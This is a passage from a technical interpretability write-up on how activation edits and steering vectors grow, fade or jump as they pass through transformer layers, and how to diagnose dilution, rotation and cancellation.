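The routes can also be weak or offset each other. Suppose a change passes through 25 blocks, which gives it 33,554,432 routes, and each block's response is a tenth as long as the change it receives. If every response points the same way as the change, each block multiplies the change's length by 1.1, and the change ends up 10.8 times as long. If every response is at right angles to the change, the change ends up 1.13 times as long. If every response points the opposite way, 7% of the change's length is left.

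Even in the first case, most routes contribute little. Routes through at most four blocks are less than 0.05% of the total but contribute 10.1 of the final 10.8.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this expansion for image classifiers. In a network with 54 blocks, over 95% of the routes passed through 19 to 35 blocks. The gradient along a route shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, and routes through more than about 20 blocks contributed almost none of it. Deleting any one block removes half of the routes, but for most blocks this did not noticeably affect accuracy.

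*Wider or Deeper* (2016) repeated the gradient measurement on four image networks. Three gave the same result, but in the fourth, the gradients through the long routes were closer in size to those through the short ones. How much the long routes matter seems to depend on the trained network, and neither paper tested language models.

Strong routes can also cancel each other, leaving little or no net effect. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) studied a neuron in a small digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but barely affected the score for "3". They computed the contribution of all 16,384 routes from that neuron through the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions were about as large as for digits where the neuron had a big effect, but for the 3 they cancelled. A small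 change in one of the later layers could upset this balance, so a weak total effect on one prompt does not guarantee a weak effect on another.

### Why direction matters

The gain of a change is its length at the target layer divided by its length at the source layer. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian shows how gain depends on direction. It writes the Jacobian as

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, w_i^\top$$

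where the $w_i$ are perpendicular input directions of length one, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the gains. A change along $w_i$ arrives along $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ times as long. The largest singular value is the largest gain that any direction can have.

In the three-block example, the singular values are 2.92 and 0.68. The direction with the larger gain is roughly $(0.26, 0.97)$, while $(1, 0)$ has a gain of exactly 1.

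The contrast can be much greater in a wide stream. Let the stream have 4,096 entries, and let one singular value be 20 and the other 4,095 be 0.5. The best direction has a gain of 20. For a random direction, the root-mean-square gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2 + 4095 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 0.59$$

A random vector of length one has a component of only about 1/64 along the best direction. The large gain turns this into 0.31, and the rest of the vector arrives with length 0.5. Even the best of a thousand random directions would probably have a gain of only about 1.2. The same layer would therefore seem to shrink changes when tested with random vectors and to be extremely sensitive when tested with the best direction. Power iteration finds this direction by repeatedly applying the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector, which doesn't require computing the whole matrix.

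Other directions have a gain close to zero. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding a component along one of them to a steering vector changes the vector but, to first order, not the logits. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues obtained vectors with different directions but similar effects when they changed the random seed.

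A large gain is not the same as a large effect on the answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, split the change at a later layer $b$ into a part along the original change at layer $a$ and a part $r$ at right angles to it:

$$\delta_b = (1 + q)\,\delta_a + r, \qquad \text{gain}^2 = (1 + q)^2 + \frac{|r|^2}{|\delta_a|^2}$$

In the three-block example, $q = -1$ and $r = (0, 1)$. If $r$ were $(0, -1)$, the gain would still be 1, but the effect on an output that depends on the second entry would have the opposite sign. Hu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-32B, replacing the direction of $r$ with another could change the model's answer even when $q$ and the gain stayed the same.

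### Gains in trained models

Trained models have far more uneven Jacobians than untrained ones. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They multiplied the blocks' Jacobians and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the total squared gain.

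The effective rank for all 32 blocks of Llama was 6.7, out of a possible 4,096, and for Gemma it was 5.9. For OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training produces much of the concentration. The constructed case above, with its single gain of 20, has an effective rank of about 717.

The effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts report for Llama shows that a few directions dominate. It doesn't support their conclusion that only about seven of the 4,096 directions survive from one end of the model to the other. If seven directions had a gain of 100 and all the others a gain of 1, the effective rank would be about 12, even though no direction would shrink.

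Their Jacobians also leave out most of what attention does, because each token's stream went through each block with no other tokens in the context. Attention then has only one token to attend to, so its weight is always one, and changing the queries or keys has no effect. The concentration could be stronger or weaker in a real prompt.

They also measured the ratio of the size of $A_\ell$ to that of $I + A_\ell$, which helps explain why early sources differ from late ones. The ratio fell from 0.96 in the early blocks of Llama to 0.52 in the late ones. If the responses are mostly unrelated to the direction of the change, an early block's response to a random change is about 3.6 times as long as the change, and a late block's is only 0.6 times as long. A change made early therefore passes through more blocks, and through blocks that respond more strongly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth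 Efficiently?* (2025) similarly found that the sublayers' outputs in Llama 3.1 70B became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model.

They also found only a chance-level match between the directions in which one block writes most strongly and the directions to which the next block responds most strongly. The best direction for a single block is therefore a poor predictor of the best direction for ten, and multiplying the blocks' largest gains overstates their combined gain.

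Within a block, too, the direction the block responds to often differs from the direction it writes. Block 1 in the small example responds to the first coordinate and writes to the second, so it lengthens $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ even though both eigenvalues of $I + A_1$ are 1. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this mismatch from Llama's Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7 to 45.

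One layer or checkpoint can seem to amplify changes more than another only because it received a larger change. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one block at a time, which removes that block's addition from the residual stream. In six training runs of the small model Pythia-160M, skipping a block altered the output more at the end of training than early on. But the block's addition had also grown, from 39% to 59% of the length of the stream. When they rescaled the changes to equal relative size, the output changed slightly less at later checkpoints than at early ones.

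### How the length of a change varies with depth

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made small but finite random changes to a token's embedding and measured the length of the resulting difference in the residual stream after each layer. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 entries. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last few. The pattern was the same in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

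They then varied the size $r$ of the initial change. In the level region, the length of the difference was proportional to $r^{0.993}$, with an uncertainty of 0.007 in the exponent. The linear approximation predicts an exponent of exactly 1. Doubling the initial change therefore multiplied the later one by about 1.99, close to the predicted factor of 2. The relation broke down at the smallest sizes because the 16-bit arithmetic could no longer represent the differences.

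This is good evidence that the linear approximation holds for small random changes. It doesn't extend to a steering vector whose norm is a third of the residual stream's, which can push later layers well outside the range where their responses are proportional to the change. An exponent near 1 also doesn't determine the gain, since a change that shrank to a hundredth of its size could give the same exponent.

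In the level region, the length of the change stays about constant, but its size relative to the residual stream falls as the stream grows. Jaca and colleagues measured the length, not the relative size.

They attribute the growth to attention and the MLPs. The largest gain of each was above 1 in every layer, and the MLPs also lengthened the average random change in all but the first few layers. The normalising steps counteract this growth.

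### How well linear maps predict later streams

Another approach is to fit a linear map to recorded activations instead of computing the Jacobian. Szablewski and Masiak (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Activation Transport Operators*. They recorded the residual stream at 250,000 tokens of ordinary text and used regression to predict a token's stream at layer 10 or 20 from its stream up to ten layers earlier.

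The predictions were tested on features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the stream into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature's $R^2$ is the share of its variation that the map predicted. When predicting layer 10 from one or four layers earlier, the maps predicted many features almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.95. Fewer features reached this level over longer distances, and fewer did at layer 20 than at layer 10.

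As a further test, they replaced the real stream with the predicted one at five of 256 tokens and measured how much worse the model predicted text. For predictions across ten layers, the damage was 7.1% of that caused by setting the stream to zero at those tokens, and for predictions across fewer than five layers it was under 1.2%.

These results are encouraging, but zeroing the stream is an easy baseline to beat. The skip connection carries the earlier stream forward unchanged, so copying it would predict part of the later one. Without a comparison against copying, it is hard to tell how much the fitted maps learned about the layers in between.

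The maps also measure something slightly different from the Jacobian, because regression captures any correlation in ordinary text. Suppose French text always activates direction $a$ at layer 5 and direction $b$ at layer 10, but the model computes $b$ from something else. The regression may predict $b$ from $a$, even though adding $a$ at layer 5 would not produce $b$. The Jacobian from layer 5 to layer 10 would show this, because it measures what happens when $a$ alone changes.

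Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many of the stream's 2,304 dimensions the layers transport linearly: 2,198 across one layer, 1,453 across seven and 1,291 across ten. These estimates aren't comparable with the effective rank of about seven in Llama, which weights each direction by its squared gain, so a few large gains dominate it. The transport estimate first rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, which removes differences in gain. It then measures how evenly the correlations between the two layers are spread, not how strong they are. If all the correlations were 0.1, the estimate would be the full 2,304 dimensions, even though the earlier stream would predict only 1% of the variation in the later one.

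The Jacobian itself predicted the effects of steering fairly well in one test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) averaged Jacobians over many inputs and used them to build a vector for each of 300 words. In 18 of the 19 models tested, adding a word's vector around the middle of the model made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words. The averaged Jacobian also predicted which other words would become more or less likely. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, compared with 0.04 or less when the words were shuffled. So a linear map can get the order of the effects mostly right even for an edit strong enough to change the top word. However, these edits were made about halfway through the model, and an edit at an early layer has to pass through about twice as many blocks.

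Hu and colleagues had less success predicting which of Qwen3-32B's correct answers to multiple-choice questions would become wrong when they reworded the questions. Their linear prediction took the change that rewording made to the last token's residual stream halfway up the model and multiplied it by the gradient of the answer's margin. It ranked a failure above a non-failure 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking the questions by how narrowly the model had preferred the correct answer before the rewording gave 87%.

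One likely reason is that rewording a question changes the residual streams of many tokens, while the prediction used only the last token's stream. Halfway through the model, that stream does not yet contain the differences at the other tokens, which later attention layers bring in. A prediction for a whole prompt has to include every token the edit affects.

### Spread to other tokens

Attention passes on a change in two ways. With $w_{ij}$ and $v_j$ again standing for a head's attention weights and values, a small change alters the head's output at token $i$ by

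$$\Delta o_i \approx \sum_j w_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta w_{ij}\,v_j$$

The first sum contains the changed values, and the second contains the changed weights. Suppose the tenth token gives 5% of its attention to the third. It receives 5% of the change in the third token's value through the first sum. If the change also raises the attention score between them by 1, the weight rises from 5% to 12.5%. The tenth token then receives two and a half times as much of the third token's value, including the part the edit didn't change, and less of the other tokens' values.

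The first sum is an average, so it can't amplify the change more than the value and output matrices do. Jaca and colleagues note that any further amplification has to come from the second sum, which is zero when all of a token's attention is on a single other token. In every layer of their model, attention was far less concentrated than that, so the attention weights could still change.

With several tokens, the product of $I + A_\ell$ for one token is incomplete because it omits the effects of one token on another. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its own linear maps also gain terms connecting tokens when the input is longer. The full Jacobian has a block for every pair of tokens, and the blocks that lead from a token to an earlier one are zero. For 100 tokens and a stream of 4,096 entries per token, the Jacobian is a 409,600 × 409,600 matrix.

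More layers also give a change more routes from one token to another. A change at the third token can reach the fifth directly in any one block, or it can move to the fourth in one block and to the fifth in a later one. Two blocks allow three such routes, and 25 blocks allow 325. A layer that limits attention to a window of 128 tokens can carry the change forward by at most 127 tokens, but the next layer can carry it further.

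A change can spread to later tokens even in an untrained network. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a random vector to every token of one sentence in a list of nine. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the stream of a later, unedited token. In OLMo 3 networks with random weights, the classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list, and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. Without the added vector, it was right about 11% of the time, the same as guessing. The added vectors were eight times as long as a typical stream, so the result shows only that the architecture can carry a very large change that far.

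A change can reach a later token without affecting the answer. In another test, Rubin and colleagues added a vector in an early layer of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in training, a classifier reading the residual stream at layer 24 identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

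The accuracy of these answers depended heavily on the depth of the edit. In the finished model, accuracy was 89.6% for vectors added at layer 0 and only 37.7% for vectors of the same relative size added at layer 6. Vectors added at layer 6 still had 57 of the model's 64 blocks ahead of them, so the number of remaining blocks can hardly explain the drop. How the first few blocks process the vector seems to matter more. The comparison favours layer 0 somewhat, because Rubin and colleagues chose that setting for its high accuracy.

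### Spread into generated text

Cached keys and values carry a change into the generated text. If someone edits the residual streams only at the prompt tokens and then switches the edit off, every new token still attends to keys and values computed from the edited streams. Removing the hook therefore does not restore the model's original behaviour until the cache is cleared. Earlier edits also change more of the cache. In a 36-block model, an edit after block 10 changes the keys and values stored by 26 blocks, compared with six for an edit after block 30.

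An edit can also affect later tokens by changing which token the model picks. Suppose the model always picks the most likely token, and the two highest logits are 5.0 for "Yes" and 4.9 for "No". Raising "No" by 0.05 relative to "Yes" doesn't change the text, but raising it by 0.2 makes the model pick "No" and continue from there. Because "No" and "Yes" have different embeddings, the change then enters at the first block and affects every block, including those below the source layer.

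Jaca and colleagues found this pattern when they made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and let the model generate text without randomness. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, the original and altered runs first produced the same words, and the difference between their streams sometimes even shrank. At some point the two runs produced different tokens, and their text soon diverged.

They describe this as a sign of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, but the evidence for that is thin. The separation came in jumps, and they acknowledge that exponential curves usually fitted it badly. Picking the top token turns a continuous quantity into a discrete choice, so any model will sometimes jump in this way when two tokens have nearly equal scores, whether or not its layers amplify small changes. Rounding may also have contributed, because the initial changes had lengths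 of 0.00035 or 0.0004, close to the limit of 16-bit precision.

Their test of attention's role is more convincing. They limited every token to attending to itself and a fixed number of tokens before it. When each token could attend only to itself, the two runs never diverged. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium windows they stayed together, because both had generated the same tokens by the time the altered prompt was out of reach. With long windows the prompt remained within reach, and the runs diverged, but later than with very short ones. Shortening the window also makes the model behave abnormally, so the exact lengths mean little, but the results fit the idea that a change has to stay within attention's reach long enough to alter a choice between closely matched tokens.

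Once an edited run and an unedited run differ by a token, the difference between their activations mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of processing different text. Anyone comparing the activations should therefore check whether the two texts still match. Feeding both runs the same fixed text isolates the effect of the edit.

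## Recognising when a change fades or jumps

The Jacobian predicts the response to a very small change, but most useful edits are larger. Some edits barely affect the output until they reach a certain size, then change it abruptly. Others seem to disappear as they pass through later layers. Those layers can cancel a change by writing its negative into the residual stream. The change can also keep its full length but look smaller because the stream has grown, or turn in a direction that nobody is measuring. A longer vector helps in some of these cases and does harm in others, so the cause is worth identifying.

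### Flat stretches and sharp edges

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took ten-token snippets of web text and recorded the last token's stream just before the second block of GPT-2 small. They rotated it towards random directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence barely increased until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector instead of a stream that the model had produced, the divergence had no such flat stretch.

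A vector added at right angles to the stream must be about 0.84 times as long as the stream to turn it by 40°. A random vector 0.35 times as long turns the stream by only 19°, so in this model the change would stay well inside the plateau.

The experiment was motivated by the theory that a network may need to suppress small errors because its features interfere with each other, since networks seem to store more features than their streams have dimensions. A commenter objected that a model that simply behaves correctly would produce the same results, even without storing so many features. Heimersheim agreed that the data don't support this theory over other explanations, but still thought that some kind of error correction was needed to explain them. He also lost confidence in a second finding, that moving towards another real activation ends the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction.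 He thought that the better random baseline introduced in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) might explain much of the difference.

Plateaus don't surround every realistic-looking vector. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial streams from sparse autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them. A large edit may therefore leave the stream somewhere less stable than where it started, and a second edit could then have more effect than it would have had alone.

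Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations. One of their prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other ended in "in" instead of "very". After the first layer, only the last token's stream differs between the two. Call these streams $A$ and $B$. They replaced the last token's stream with

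$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final stream had moved from its value at $\alpha = 0$. In Qwen2-0.5B the distance stayed low, jumped, and levelled off again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions, "quiet" and "a", followed a similar curve. They call the flat parts stable regions.

For similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one in "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues take this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region. However, they plotted each distance as a fraction of the distance at $\alpha = 1$, so a tiny total change and a large one can both give a straight line. To establish that the activations lie in the same region, they would also need to show that the unscaled distance is small.

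The edges form during training. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated extracts from books, the curves were nearly straight in networks with random weights. The jump became steeper as training went on, and was also steeper in larger models. Replacing the stream after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first made the curves smoother, but they still had a clear jump. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

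### How layers build an edge

Normalisation alone would produce a mild version of this curve. If $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular and equally long, the mixture halfway between them is 71% as long as either, and its direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends.

That turns out not to be the main cause. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post on GPT-2 Large, moved between activations along an arc, which avoids the drop in length, and still found plateaus. The researchers repeated the test on a version of the model that others had modified to remove LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. But this version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so its MLPs may have taken over some of what normalisation did.

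They then fixed every attention output at its average over the interpolation, which made little difference. Doing the same to the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus, so in this model the plateaus came mostly from the MLPs. Attention could also produce plateaus in principle, because as one score rises past the others, the softmax weight on it stays near 0, rises sharply, and then levels off near 1.

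No single layer makes the edge. The curves sharpened gradually from layer to layer, and the more layers lay between the edit and the measurement, the sharper they were. A toy model shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the position between the two activations, with 0 at $A$ and 1 at $B$, and let every layer replace $s$ with $3s^2 - 2s^3$, a gentle S-shaped curve:

| Layers passed | Start at 0.30 | Start at 0.45 | Start at 0.55 |
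|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The starting points 0.45 and 0.55 are still close together after one layer but at opposite ends after eight. An early-layer edit passes through more layers than the same kind of edit made later, so it should have flatter plateaus and sharper edges, which is what the post found.

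In the toy model, the curve's slope at $s = 0$ is zero, so a linear approximation using the Jacobian at $A$ predicts no effect from a move of any size. But a move to $s = 0.55$ takes the output 99.9% of the way to $B$. In a real model, the slope inside a plateau is small but not zero, so small random changes can produce the proportional responses that Jaca and colleagues measured, even in a model with sharp edges.

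A Jacobian computed on the unedited run does not show whether an edit will reach an edge. Recomputing it at several edit sizes might, because in GPT-2 Large the MLPs' Jacobians became much larger around the edge.

### Layers that write against a change

Some changes fade because later components offset them. Researchers first noticed this when they removed parts of a model. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they disabled an attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and found that this self-repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

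Part of the apparent repair after a head is removed can come from the final normalisation, without any other component responding. Suppose the final stream is $(3, 4)$ and a token's logit is the first entry divided by the stream's length, which gives 0.6. Removing a head that had written $(1, 1)$ leaves $(2, 3)$. If the divisor stayed at 5, the logit would fall to 0.4, but the new stream is shorter, so the logit is 0.55. Normalisation alone has restored about three quarters of the loss. Holding the final divisor at its original value separates this effect from real compensation.

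*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in many models, layers offset each other in ordinary use, not just when a layer is removed. Over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, the cosine between everything one layer adds to a token's stream and what the next layer adds averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern. Layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. OLMo 7B had no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training, but had begun to show it by 21%.

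A cosine of −0.2 between $a$ and $b$ indicates a modest correction. If they are equally long, adding $b$ removes a fifth of $a$, and the component of $b$ perpendicular to $a$ is 98% as long as $b$ itself.

For someone planning an edit, it matters more whether the next layer responds to a change. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by scaling $a$ in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. As they increased $a$, $b$ opposed it more strongly, almost linearly. When they removed $a$, the cosine became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, so the next layer was writing some of the missing content itself. Correction and self-repair may therefore be one response to different amounts of $a$, though Patrawala and colleagues warn that extreme scalings put the model in states that never occur in normal use.

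The correction began to weaken once the layer's contribution exceeded twice its normal size. The paper suggests, as its 2025 abstract also did, that this pattern could explain why weak steering often fails. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment scaled a layer's own contribution, whereas a steering vector can point in a direction that the layer never writes, and the next layer might not correct for it.

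To find out which directions the next layer corrects, they computed the Jacobian $J$ of its output and averaged it with its transpose. They then took the fifty eigenvectors that explained the most variance in $a$, just over 15% in total. In pairs of layers with correction, many of these eigenvectors had eigenvalues near −1 and others had eigenvalues near 0.5. In pairs without correction, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. So where there is correction, the next layer counteracts some of the directions it receives and reinforces some of the others.

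Patrawala and colleagues say that an eigenvalue of −1 means a full reversal, with nothing left of the change. This is too strong, because averaging $J$ with its transpose keeps only the part of the response that lies along the original change. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average of this matrix and its transpose has both eigenvalues equal to −1. But the layer responds to a change of $(1, 0)$ with $(-1, 2)$, so the change leaves the layer as $(0, 2)$, at a right angle to its original direction and twice as long.

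Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the correction happens because a layer writes several candidates and the next layer, which has had another chance to gather context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove two of them. They didn't test this, but it fits the kinds of token involved. In Llama 3.1 8B, newlines had an average of 12.4 corrections each, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". An edit at a newline or a number may therefore be counteracted more than the same edit at an ordinary word.

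Plateaus and layer correction were found in different models, which is a reason not to treat them as one mechanism. GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus but no consistent correction between neighbouring layers. Gemma has the correction, but it is the one family in which Janiak and colleagues did not see stable regions. The two research groups may have used different versions of these models. Still, finding one effect in a model is a poor reason to assume the other.

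### Fading without repair

Suppose someone adds a vector $v$ of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10. The cosine between the edited and unedited streams is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.894$$

Later layers then write the same vectors in both runs, all at right angles to $v$, until the unedited stream has length 100. The cosine is now $100/\sqrt{100^2 + 5^2} \approx 0.999$. It has almost returned to 1 through dilution alone, without any layer responding to $v$.

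Dilution still weakens the next sublayer's response, because the change's relative size has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. A longer vector would make up for this dilution, which is different from repair.

Let $\delta$ be the edited stream minus the unedited one at some later layer. Its projection on $v$ is $\delta \cdot v / |v|$, the length of the part that still points along $v$. The table compares several ways the change could develop, assuming it stays perpendicular to the unedited stream.

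| What happened | Stream length | Length of $\delta$ | Projection on $v$ | Cosine with unedited stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just added | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.894 |
| Dilution | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.999 |
| Rotation | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.894 |
| Cancellation | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Dilution and rotation | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.999 |

The cosine doesn't distinguish dilution from cancellation, and the projection doesn't always distinguish rotation from nearly complete cancellation. In the last row, both measures look like a full recovery, although the change has the same length as when it entered.

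In a plain pre-norm model, $v$ stays in the stream, so the projection onto $v$ can fall only if the response of later layers points partly against $v$. Those layers may also have written something new in another direction, as in the three-block example, where $(1, 0)$ became $(0, 1)$.

The length of $\delta$ is therefore the measurement that matters most. Together with the stream's length and the projection, it separates all the cases in the table. If someone has recorded only the cosine $c$ between the two streams and the ratio $\rho$ of the edited stream's length to the unedited one's, the relative size follows from

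$$\frac{|\delta|}{|h|} = \sqrt{1 + \rho^2 - 2\rho c}$$

Multiplying by the unedited stream's length $|h|$ gives the length of the change.

### What the recovery experiments measured

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as betrayal or origami to one of ten sentences in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they added a vector of length 5 at layer 2, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they added vectors at layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance.

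To explain the difference, they tracked the altered stream through the later layers. Its cosine similarity with the unedited stream rose back towards 1, and the change's projection onto the injected vector decayed exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens such changes.

The projection rules out pure dilution, so later layers wrote against the injected direction. But the two results together fit the last row of the table as well as they fit cancellation. Hahami and colleagues also tracked the ratio of the two streams' lengths, so they needed only the length of the unedited stream to calculate the length of the change and decide between the two explanations.

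Their other measurements suggest that much of the change had moved rather than vanished. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, they checked which sentence gained the most attention from the final token in each head. It was the altered sentence in all 32 heads of layer 3, but in 37% of heads on average across layers 20 to 31, where guessing would give 20%. Applying the unembedding to the final token's residual stream gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. So the model's answer at that token became more accurate over the same layers in which the injected direction faded.

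Hahami and colleagues also suggest that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the change into an answer. This seems a better explanation than weakening, since a vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. Size may also contribute, because they scaled the vectors to the same set of lengths at every layer, which makes them smaller relative to the stream wherever the stream is longer. But relative size can't be the full explanation, since Rubin and colleagues kept it equal in a similar test and still saw accuracy drop sharply between layers 0 and 6.

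An early edit failed more completely in *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026), a study of two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. These models start from a row of masked tokens and reveal them over many steps. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each stage of this process, then steered by subtracting the current stage's average and adding another stage's. At layer 29 of LLaDA, near the top, steering towards a later stage made the model more confident and steering towards an earlier one made it less confident, as intended. In shallow layers, the effects were largely indistinguishable from those of random vectors of equal length.

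Rulli and colleagues injected the early edit at layer 6 and tracked its effect with a probe for every layer. Each probe is a small network trained to estimate, from one token's stream, how much of the text the model has revealed. By the final blocks, the probes gave almost the same estimates with the edit as without it, except when the edit pushed towards the very last stage of revealing the text. Those edits left a lasting difference, especially when made early in the process.

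A probe's estimate can recover without the change going away, since the probe responds only to the parts of the stream it has learned to use. They also averaged the probe's shift over all tokens before taking its absolute value, so a shift of +0.2 at half the tokens and −0.2 at the other half would count as zero. They tracked neither the length of the change nor its projection, so dilution, rotation and cancellation all remain possible explanations.

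The output gives firmer evidence, because the early edit had no specific effect there either. But this edit may be especially easy to undo. The number of masked tokens is visible in the input, so later layers can work out the true stage again, and Rulli and colleagues think the models recompute it several times. The prompt gives later layers no similar way to correct a vector for a formal tone. The vectors also kept their natural lengths, so the comparison of shallow and deep layers doesn't control for relative size.

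In an earlier experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, moved the stream much further. They found the two directions in which the streams of Llama 3.1 8B vary most and laid a grid of points over the plane those directions define. They then replaced the stream at a chosen layer with each point in turn, which they call teleporting. The stream moved back towards its normal path when teleported at layers 7, 15 and 23. It often ended far from that path when teleported at layer 0, and further still at layer 31.

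We can conclude little from the result for layer 31, because it is the last layer and almost nothing after it could bring the stream back. The middle layers are more informative because dilution can't explain a return in raw coordinates, so later layers must have written against the displacement within the plane. However, Fernando and Guitchounts followed only the plane's two directions out of 4,096, so the rest of the difference could have stayed or grown. Each of their replacements also erased nearly everything specific to the prompt in the stream it replaced. They acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes, such as most steering vectors.

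### Why some studies report growth and others fading

In the earlier example, a vector of length 5 along $v$ was added to a stream of length 10. Suppose that some blocks later the stream has length 100, and the change consists of 0.5 along $v$ and 10 at right angles to both $v$ and the stream. The change is now twice as long as at the start, but its projection on $v$ has fallen by 90%, its relative size has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the cosine between the changed and unchanged streams has risen from 0.894 to 0.995. The same run therefore counts as amplification when measured by the length of the change, and as recovery by the other three measures.

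This largely reconciles the published results, which could both be true of the same model. Jaca and colleagues measured length and saw changes grow in the first few layers, while Hahami and colleagues measured a projection and a cosine and saw changes decay.

The experiments also differ in other important ways. Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to the embedding, while Hahami and colleagues added concept vectors a few layers up. Random vectors fall mostly into directions with low gain. At layer 29, Rulli and colleagues' random vectors had about half the effect of their learned ones. The size of a change can also reverse the result within a single model. In GPT-2 small, rotating the residual stream by 20° in a random direction leaves the output nearly the same, so testing only that size would suggest that the model absorbs every change.

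Whether a change appears to fade can also depend on which token is measured. The change may shrink at the edited token after attention has already copied its effect to the end of the prompt. A change made in an early layer has more blocks in which to spread, but in many models it also passes through most of the layers that correct each other, and its plateaus are flatter. Any claim that early changes grow or fade should therefore include the direction, relative size, layer, token and measure.

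### Symptoms and tests

Measurements of length and direction show whether a change was cancelled. To see how that affected the output, the edited model can be run again with every later sublayer's output frozen at its value from the unedited run, at all tokens. The vector then reaches the end of the stack intact, and only the final normalisation still responds to it. If the output changes much more than in the ordinary edited run, the later layers were offsetting the edit. In the three-block example, an output that depends on the first entry would change by 1 in the frozen run and by 0 in the ordinary one. Freezing one sublayer at a time then shows which sublayers produce the offset.

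| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The cosine with the unedited stream returns to 1 | Dilution or cancellation | Track the length of $\delta$: dilution leaves it steady, cancellation shortens it |
| The projection on $v$ falls | Rotation or cancellation | Compare the projection with the length of $\delta$: after rotation the length stays up |
| A probe returns to its normal estimate | Cancellation, or a change the probe doesn't pick up | Track the length of $\delta$ and look at the probe's shift token by token |
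| The output stays flat as the size rises, then jumps | The edge of a stable region | Sweep the size in small steps on fixed text, and look for a jump in the final stream at the same size |
| The generated text jumps but the logits move smoothly | Two tokens with nearly equal scores | Compare the logits just before the first token that differs |
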